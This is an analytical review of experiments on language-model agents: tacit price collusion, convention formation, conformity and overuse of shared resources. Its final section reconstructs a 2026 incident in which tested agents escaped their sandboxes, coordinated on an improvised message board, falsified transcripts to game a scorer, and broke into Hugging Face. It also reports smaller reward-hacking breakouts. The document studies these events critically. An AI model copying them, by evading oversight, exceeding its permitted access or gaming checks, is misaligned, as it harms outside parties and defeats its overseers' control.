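The study can't establish this as firmly as an experiment could. A station's estimated adoption date may be wrong, and what looks like software may be a new manager's habits. Owners also choose whether to adopt, and statistical corrections for that choice depend on assumptions. Nobody forced a station to cut its price, so either punishment or a shared failure to undercut could explain the result. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that prices can rise for all sellers when only some of them get faster pricing technology. A general rise in prices after firms adopt software is therefore much weaker evidence of coordination than the difference between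 one adopter and two.

### Language models and the wording of their instructions

Language models need no long training in a particular market, so the objection about time does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

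Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority. One, here called the profit prompt, added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Prices ended above the competitive level under both the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. They were much higher under the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also answered that lower prices usually sell more, so the undercutting prompt didn't supply missing knowledge. It apparently changed what the agents focused on. A firm could choose either wording without thinking about collusion.

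To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had originally, which is causal evidence that such a plan raises prices. However, only about 0.3% of the sentences (239 of 88,419) mentioned a price war, so explicit worries about price wars probably explain only part of the effect.

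The agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a rival did, and this response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with reward and punishment, but an agent that simply followed its rival's price would produce much the same pattern. Forcing an agent to cut its price and checking whether the cut is profitable is a more demanding test.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. Average prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs under the profit prompt and 29% under the undercutting prompt. They exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs under the profit prompt and in none under the undercutting prompt. The prompt's wording affected prices in this model too, but prices were not consistently high, as they had been in the original experiment. Fish and colleagues report that their findings also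 hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4.

### Markets in which the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differ from each other, using a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ten runs per condition. Two agents told to value future profits settled at an average price of 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. That is most of the way to the monopoly price, which is 31% above the competitive one, and the profit gain by the formula above is about 90%.

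Most differences between the sellers reduced prices. The average price was 10% above the competitive level when one agent was told to consider only the current period, and 7% above when one could not see its rival's past prices. When the rival was a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning, or 8% above if it was still learning. Pairing the model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters made little difference to prices, which still ended 21% above the competitive level, but the agents took more than twice as long to get there.

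The theory predicts that hiding information makes coordination harder to sustain. If a rival has only a 10% chance of detecting a seller's price cuts in each period, the threshold for δ in the earlier example rises from 0.39 to about 0.87, because the rival is less likely to notice the cuts and retaliate.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers eventually breaks up the coordination. Their stronger evidence is that four sellers took much longer to settle and five never settled within 1,000 periods. They also report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, and Lee calculates 1.33 for four sellers in the same standard market. If Keppo and colleagues kept the market's other settings unchanged, their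 four sellers charged about 23% more than the competitive price, roughly the same markup as with two sellers.

Bichler and colleagues show that how a firm sets up its model can matter as much as which model it uses. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price each period could keep prices high even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Other agents saw only summaries of their own past profits and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 periods. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

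Mixing the two kinds of set-up could produce a cycle that Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One agent posts a high price, the other learns to charge a little less, and the first occasionally drops its price briefly to win customers. An evaluator who waits for prices to settle would miss this cycle, and should instead average profits over its full length.

Lee ran the widest comparison of different models. In each market, four sellers competed for 200 periods. Either all four used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different one. Lee used the cheapest versions from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each kind of market 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

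| Models in the market | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Overall, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Lee argues that which models are present matters more than variety itself. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices, and markets with GPT rarely settled at all. This pattern is tentative, because no individual mixture's effect remained significant in the main test after correction for seven comparisons.

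Much of the evidence suggests shared habits rather than collusion, which Lee calls "a property of the model". In every run, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing a rival's price. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as stable cooperation.

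Because price cuts drew so little punishment, a cut would often have raised the seller's profit. By Lee's calculation, a seller that drops to 1.50 while three others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and earned more. Lee observed only price cuts that occurred naturally and did not force any, so the evidence is not conclusive. It still suggests that high prices in this experiment came less from a threat of punishment than from where the models started and how soon they stopped adjusting. Copies of one model can look coordinated because they share a starting point.

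### Telling pricing skill from an effect that needs two sellers

A model's pricing skill can be tested without competitors. When Keppo and colleagues' agent was the only seller, it came within 1% of the monopoly price by trial and error, without being told how demand worked. Fish and colleagues used a similar test to choose GPT-4 for their main experiment. Garra found that the older DeepSeek-V3 failed the test, which made it unsuitable for studying coordination, because its high or low prices could have been mistakes.

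Skill alone doesn't lead a pricing agent to charge high prices when it has a competitor. Two copies of Keppo and colleagues' agent charged the competitive price when told to care only about the current period, and 22% more when told to value the future. The model was equally capable in both cases, but only the second instruction gave it a reason to consider how its rival would respond later.

An evaluator can separate the two more directly by replacing the rival with a recording of its past prices. If the recorded price is 1.925, a skilled seller should eventually find that charging about 1.66 earns more, because the recorded prices won't drop in response. An agent that still keeps its price high is following a habit or has failed to learn.

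| Test | Skill without coordination | Tacit coordination | Habit or failed learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is the only seller | It finds the monopoly price | It finds the monopoly price | It may miss the monopoly price |
| The rival is a recording with high prices | The agent undercuts | The agent undercuts once it learns that the rival never reacts | The agent keeps its price high |
| Two live sellers, one forced to cut | Prices were already near the competitive level | The other seller cuts too, the forced cut loses money, and prices return | The other seller doesn't react, or the forced cut pays |

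The recording must be long enough for the agent to learn that its rival never reacts. An agent that expects retaliation may hold its price for some time, especially if its notes warn against price wars. The evaluator can shorten this period in a second set of runs by telling the agent that the rival's prices are fixed in advance. If the agent then undercuts the rival, it probably held its price earlier because it expected the rival to respond.

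## Experimenting on populations of language-model agents

Pricing experiments usually put two to five language models in one market and ask each for a price. Other experiments use groups of up to a thousand agents to study which names they settle on, whether they agree, and how they share a scarce resource. Researchers can also run each agent alone, but many omit this comparison. Some well-known results look quite different once someone adds it.

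### Choosing the set-up

The number of agents matters because a pattern can appear or disappear as a group grows. But large groups are expensive to simulate. If 1,000 agents each make ten choices, and the model reads the other 999 opinions every time, one run takes 10,000 long queries. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran their GPT-4 Turbo simulation five times for most group sizes, three times with 500 agents and only once with 1,000.

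Most experiments fill the group with copies of one model. Because the copies don't differ in ability, it is easier to trace a pattern to their interaction, but they may also agree more readily than a mixed population would. What each agent is shown is just as important. An agent shown only its latest partners' choices can pick up a habit from them, while one shown everyone's choices can join the majority directly.

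The null model, or baseline, can come from a formula, from random choices, or from the same model working alone. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) included a lone model in one of its 15 experiments. Given an ambiguous request, GPT-4o alone asked the user for clarification. When the same model filled the roles in a travel-planning or trading team, the team never asked, in any of four versions. Something about the team setup suppressed the question, but the cause could be the narrow role instructions as much as the messages between agents.

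Each repeat has to rerun the whole group, because 24 agents that influence each other produce only one independent result. A small number of runs also leaves much uncertainty. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent tried to pass a secret number to a second, while a third blocked any message with numerical content. The attempt failed in all ten runs, but that is still compatible with a success rate as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The experiment also used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

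### Naming conventions without a leader

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can settle on a shared name with nobody in charge. In the main experiment, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 copies of a model at random. Each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention a wider population.

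Groups built on each of the four models reached a convention, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents converged at a similar speed. This is a fairly pure case of population-level emergence, because each agent's goal was to match its current partner and the group-wide convention arose from many such encounters.

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should win equally often if they were interchangeable. This was partly because agents had preferences before they had any history. When they could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A at the start, and the groups settled on A. Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, to look for a group bias that individual agents lacked. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, but groups of the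 same model favoured M.

The bias came from how agents responded to their past encounters. They nearly always repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure. But an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M in 56.3% of their third encounters. Each extra choice of M makes M more likely to succeed next time, so a slight preference for M can grow into a convention.

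This complicates Ashery and colleagues' claim that single agents are unbiased, which they base on agents with an empty memory. An evaluator could find the lean towards M without a group, by giving one agent the eight histories in writing. Interaction supplies real histories and magnifies the lean, which is a group effect, but the model already has the lean. A developer could therefore look for such biases before deployment, provided the tests include histories like those the agents will have.

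Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. With language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used.

In groups of Llama 3.1 agents, the weaker convention collapsed even without a committed minority. Runs without one are therefore an essential control, since an experimenter could otherwise credit the minority with a change that would have happened anyway. Comparisons between models are rough because the Llama 3 groups had 48 members who remembered three encounters, while the other groups had 24 who remembered five. A shorter memory probably makes an old convention easier to displace.

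### How large a group can agree

In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, every agent starts with one of two opinions at random. A program picks one agent at a time, shows it the opinions of all the others and asks it to choose again. Neither opinion is better, and the agents get no reward for agreeing. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models they tested, the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is close to

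P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The coefficient β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

Suppose 60% of the group hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion just under 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. A lasting majority in a large group requires β above 1. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

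For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a maximum group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. They conclude that the limit rises exponentially with a model's ability, measured by its score on the MMLU exam, and that the best models' limits exceed the roughly 200 members typical of informal human groups.

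Ability matters across a wide range. With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet its limit is less than a tenth as high. The limit also depends on the set-up. In the naming experiment, where agents earned points for matching and met one partner at a time, groups of 200 had no trouble agreeing.

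*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the falling β to models judging the size of a majority less accurately in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues found that list length made no major difference in simple counting tasks, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A model might still count accurately when asked to count but not when asked for an opinion. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also gives a limit of about 50 for Llama 3 70B instead of 30. Different definitions may explain the gap. The paper places the limit where β falls to 1, but full agreement requires a higher β, so a falling β crosses that threshold first, at a smaller group size.

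Neither opinion in these experiments is correct, so a high limit shows only that a model's agents readily follow one another. This helps when a group has to agree on a meeting place, but it would be dangerous when agents are deciding whether to sell an asset.

### Collusion, conformity and overuse

Huang and colleagues looked for harmful patterns directly. In their market, three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to supply, and the lowest price won the sale. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over its ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the prompt also gave them a patient personality.

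These numbers are too small to rank the prompts. If wording made no difference, a gap as large as zero versus three would still arise about one time in six. The sellers could also message each other, so their coordination was not tacit in the sense used here. Nor did the experiment force a price cut to see whether the other sellers would punish it. Tests like those of Calvano and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of collusion.

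To test conformity, Huang and colleagues had seven agents judge a news story by its popularity and three check its sources, while another agent wrote the verdict. The story was false, but six of ten final verdicts called it true. The experimenters had set up the majority to be wrong by giving the false story more likes and views. The result therefore does not show whether the final agent sided with the majority because it was larger or because the popular sources seemed more convincing.

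A second experiment comes closer to an answer because it reversed the majority. Analysts wanted to fix an overheating phone by slowing its processor, while engineers correctly blamed the software. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator who initially favoured the engineers sided with the analysts in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, a moderator who initially favoured the analysts sided with the engineers in three of four runs. The moderator usually joined the majority, which helped when the majority was right, but each version had only four runs.

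In the experiment on overuse, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total requested, T, exceeded 20, each agent received its request multiplied by (20/T)². If all five ask for 4 units, each receives 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each. If all five ask for 8, each receives 2.

An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do. The agents overused the server whether the prompt put their own work first, put the shared limit first or left the priority open. Overuse was worst when their own work came first. Interaction isn't needed to explain the overuse, because five selfish agents unaware of each other would also overload the server. Telling the agents to put the shared limit first only partly offset a rule that rewards asking for more.

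### Do abler agents make better groups?

Agents can also overload a resource when they ask for the right amount on average. Suppose seven agents share a resource with room for two, and each asks for it with probability 2/7 in every round. Average demand is then two. If the agents decide independently,

P(overload) = 1 − (5/7)<sup>7</sup> − 7(2/7)(5/7)<sup>6</sup> − 21(2/7)<sup>2</sup>(5/7)<sup>5</sup> = 32%.

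The mean excess over capacity, counting rounds without overload as zero, is 0.46. If the seven instead acted as one herd, with all of them asking with probability 2/7 and otherwise none, average demand would still be two. Overload would happen slightly less often, in 29% of rounds, so counting overloads alone would make the herd look safer. But demand would exceed capacity by five in each overload, raising the mean excess to 1.43, about three times as high.

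In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language models play a game of this kind. An agent scored a point for requesting the resource when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The agents saw recent attendance but exchanged no messages. With four agents and room for two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31% of rounds.

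Mori and Johnson suggest that capable agents make correlated choices because they reason similarly. If each pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance ratio that measures herding is 1 + (N − 1)ρ for N agents. But correlation alone can't explain the 72.5% overload rate. The capacity is two, so an overload requires at least three requests. If average demand were two, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds, so the large models must have made more than two requests per round on average.

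The scoring rule encourages overload. If all four agents ask with the same probability, and none could score more by changing its own, each asks about 65% of the time and the group overloads in 57% of rounds, close to the result for the smaller models. The coin-tossing baseline keeps average demand at capacity, whereas the models were instructed to maximise their own points. Comparing the two is reasonable when choosing a controller for a power grid, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned badly.

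The difference between large and small models is also doubtful. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs differed in personality prompts and sources of randomness as well as model size. Their 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. They place 19 of 20 large-model agents from groups of four in a cluster whose members took part in overloads in an average of 20.6% of rounds. But if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds and each involved at least three of the four agents, the average agent must have taken part in overloads in at least 54% of rounds. Either the two results come from different runs or one is wrong.

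The paper's "tribes" are statistical clusters of this sort. An algorithm sorted 154 agents from 43 separate runs into three types by how often they asked and how well they did. Most members of a tribe never played together, so the tribes are types of behaviour, not groups that formed during the game.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports a follow-up by Neil Johnson, who also led the search for very fast stock-market crashes. He used seven agents based on tiny models with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model reads recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all digits that would fit within the capacity. This gives the forecast f, the chance that there will be room. The program then uses a number d, the agent's disposition, to set the probability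 of asking:

d × f + (1 − d)(1 − f).

If f is 30%, an agent with d = 1 requests the resource 30% of the time and one with d = 0 requests it 70% of the time. In the more sophisticated versions, the program adjusts d during the game. In the most sophisticated, it also sorts agents into tribes under rules for loyalty and defection. The language model supplies only the forecast and receives no information about the resource, the capacity or the tribes.

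Johnson finds that the simplest population overloads least when the ratio of capacity to agents is below about 0.5, and the most sophisticated populations overload least above it. He recommends that designers choose their technology by this ratio. However, each agent in the simplest population asks at random, with a probability already set to capacity divided by the number of agents, and doesn't use a language model's forecast.

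The crossover also appears when agents decide by flipping coins. The table compares seven agents whose coins are weighted to match the capacity with seven who ask half the time regardless of capacity.

| Capacity for seven agents | Ratio | Overload when coins match the capacity | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
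| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

Even without models, learning or tribes, the better choice changes between capacities of three and four, which fall on either side of a ratio of 0.5. At a capacity of one, the fair coins produce an overload in 94% of rounds, compared with the 91.5% Johnson reports for his most sophisticated population. He also notes that when capacity is plentiful, average demand in that population stays at three or four, close to the fair coins' 3.5. Much of the crossover therefore probably occurs because average demand is near half the group's size.

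When the resource was scarce, the tribes did reduce overload by about 12 percentage points compared with the same agents without tribes. But Johnson wrote the grouping rule, so this is evidence only about that rule, and he leaves open whether agents would form such groups themselves. Some agents in tribes won 84% of rounds at a capacity of one, but mostly by going without the resource, because holding back during an overload counts as a win.

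Neither experiment establishes the claim in Johnson's title. His study varies learning, diversity and grouping, not the models' intelligence, and for larger models it relies on the comparison that Mori and Johnson say may be confounded. A better test would change only the model and keep the prompts, group size and randomness the same.

Other results suggest that the effect of ability depends on the rewards. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which a packer lost points while waiting for a slower picker. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, the packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it never did, and in one run it waited until its score reached −18.8. They count taking over the picking as a breach of the packer's assigned role, but it also relieved a bottleneck. More capable agents may be better at finding ways to earn rewards, which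 helps a group only if the rewards are for things the group needs.

### Behaviour that the group did not create

Prompts can supply the pattern that an experiment is meant to discover. Mori and Johnson told some agents that they were optimists who expect the bar not to be too crowded. Three such agents sharing one place overloaded it in 89% of rounds, while three cautious agents did so in 25%. Three agents that each independently asked for the place 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds, so herding isn't needed to explain the optimists' result. The measured correlations between the optimists were close to zero.

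In a medical experiment by Huang and colleagues, a team of agents followed a senior doctor's wrong treatment plan in all ten runs when the prompts called the doctor highly experienced, and in none of ten without that description. This is clear evidence that a label can override a correct recommendation, but the experimenters wrote the label. An experiment's rules can also steer agents. In a queue for computing time, agent A could move one other agent to the front after finishing a job. B was already next in line, so C was the only agent whose place A could improve. A moved C to the front in four of six runs and never chose B, which looked like an alliance between A and C.

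Agents' behaviour can also come from their training text. The game in Mori and Johnson is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which economists have discussed since 1994, and their prompts kept the bar setting. A model that has been trained on discussions of the problem may repeat a familiar strategy or story. Experimenters can test for this by changing the setting, labels and payoffs so that the remembered answer would be wrong. Ashery and colleagues found similar results when they used other letters and prompts, which makes recall a less likely explanation for their findings.

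Field studies avoid artificial games, but researchers may mistake human behaviour for an agent's. In 2026, De Marzo and Garcia published a study of collective behaviour on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. A person can write a post there under an agent's name or tell the agent exactly what to post, so a wave of similar posts could come from a few people with many accounts. To rule this out, researchers need logs that link each post to a model's output and to the instructions behind it, and they should count owners as well as accounts.

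A company that runs its own simulation, such as Emergence World, can log every action, but outsiders see only what it publishes. No independent group has replicated Emergence World, so its results are weak evidence about agent populations in general. A replication would need the full prompts, the exact model versions, the rules of the simulated world and the logs of every run, including any unreported ones. A second team could then change the prompt wording, the model and the number of agents one at a time, and run each agent alone for comparison.

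## Attributing an incident when able models also cooperate

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, logs that outsiders rarely get to see. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

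The agents were very capable, nearly all of them ran the same model, and they worked together. An observer could therefore blame either the model or the crowd. To tell how much each contributed, an investigator needs to know what the same model would have done alone and what another model would have done in the same crowd.

### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough computation to run for days. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

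That isolation failed because the agents shared an internal service for installing software and found that they could leave each other messages there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service.

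Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, but the agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

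On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server, and other agents spread from there. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the machines' worker processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

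At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its systems.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The attackers were therefore close to a monoculture, a population whose members all run the same model.

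### Coordinators, specialists and volunteers

The agents soon divided the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some looking for security flaws, others searching for credentials, and others concentrating on communication. The main early coordinator arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. That agent gave the coordinator its notes, and the coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

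Other agents took over the coordination once the attack on Hugging Face began. But most participants seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks, without needing orders. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels.

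The agents also made rules for sharing equipment. They could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One team let only one agent write to a shared store. When that agent's file disappeared and it did not reply, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked it. The rules often worked less well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead, and others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

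Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the coordinator told recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its own environment, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Others then warned the board not to repeat the test. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to end its run early but agreed after others urged it to make the sacrifice.

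Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards peers. But the volunteers often had little to lose, because many had already seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Agents also often shared discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves, and these are clearer cases of altruism.

### Gaps in the evidence

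OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when making some drafting decisions.

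The investigators' evidence became much more complete over three visits. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and those transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

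Some of the transcripts are unreliable because agents falsified parts of at least 96 of them, or about 7%. Every falsification the investigators found was a small test, but they could have missed a more skilful one.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was, which would bias the evidence towards attributing the incident to the group.

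The investigators could not run the research model, and this is the most serious limit on attribution. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. Wijk and colleagues could study what the agents did in July but could not rerun any of it with one condition changed.

### What the agents gained from each other

Wijk and colleagues list several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability "likely would not have been able to accomplish on their own". The group of agents built altered versions of many test programs, developed tools for falsifying transcripts, and learned part of the command that starts the scorer. But the investigators say they can't judge how hard these milestones were without more experiments. The agents also never found a general way to fool the scorer, so some of their coordination may have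 been wasted effort. The list covers their attempts to cheat on the test, not the break-in at Hugging Face.

The discovery about the scorer command is the strongest evidence of a group effect. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, and the scorer starts only afterwards, so a lone agent can't learn from its own scoring, however skilled it is. On the board, an agent could arrange for a message to reach the others after its own run had ended. The discovery took several agents because one had to finish while others were still running and could use the information.

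In the attack itself, agents probably benefited most from building on each other's discoveries. Suppose that an attack requires three discoveries and that each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. If the chances are independent, an isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If agents post every discovery on a board, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of success exceeds 99.99%.

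In the real incident, the chances of success at each step were less independent than in the example. The agent that found the credentials also found the first way into a server, and an agent that is good at one step is probably good at the next. A lone agent therefore had a better chance than in the example. The calculation explains why sharing can matter so much in a long attack, but it can't measure how much sharing mattered in this one.

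Agents also joined the attack very quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed the first way in. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined soon after. In total, about 700 of the board's 1,200 users attacked, so only about a third of those outside the group of 533 can have taken part.

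The agents joined quickly, but this doesn't prove that they persuaded each other. Most of them were copies of the same model, wanted the same information about the scorer and read the same announcement. They learned of the break-in from the board, but a single copy working alone might have reacted to that news in the same way.

Some evidence points to direct influence between agents. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems might do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. A few agents read about the attack on the same board and refused to take part. In another case, one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and a second vetoed the idea as social engineering. The group could therefore also restrain its members, although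 this was rare.

### What the model contributed

The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The difference between the two models is therefore more likely to come from training than from scale. This makes the research model's role in the attack weak evidence of an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues, since showing one would require comparing smaller and larger models.

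Of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for contact with the board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of 700 attackers ran the research model, about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents. This comparison is rough because the 95% is approximate and the two groups may have had different budgets or arrived at different times. The public reports also omit how many agents of each model OpenAI started, so nobody outside the company can tell which model was more likely to find the board.

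Single agents also crossed boundaries. According to OpenAI, during training in 2026, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular update time. The site offered no way to set it, so the agent gained full control of the machine and changed the time. On 9 July, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. These breaches were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they show that an agent can decide to break out, and succeed, without a group.

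The habit of setting up message boards also seems to have come partly from the model. The founder of the main board didn't know that other agents had started one about five hours earlier. Two agents also independently invented personal mailboxes a few hours apart. We would expect such repeated invention if training had given each copy the same idea. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents, so the habit is probably not unique to this model.

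OpenAI traces the habit to training with an official tool that lets agents delegate work to each other, and believes the models generalised from it to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

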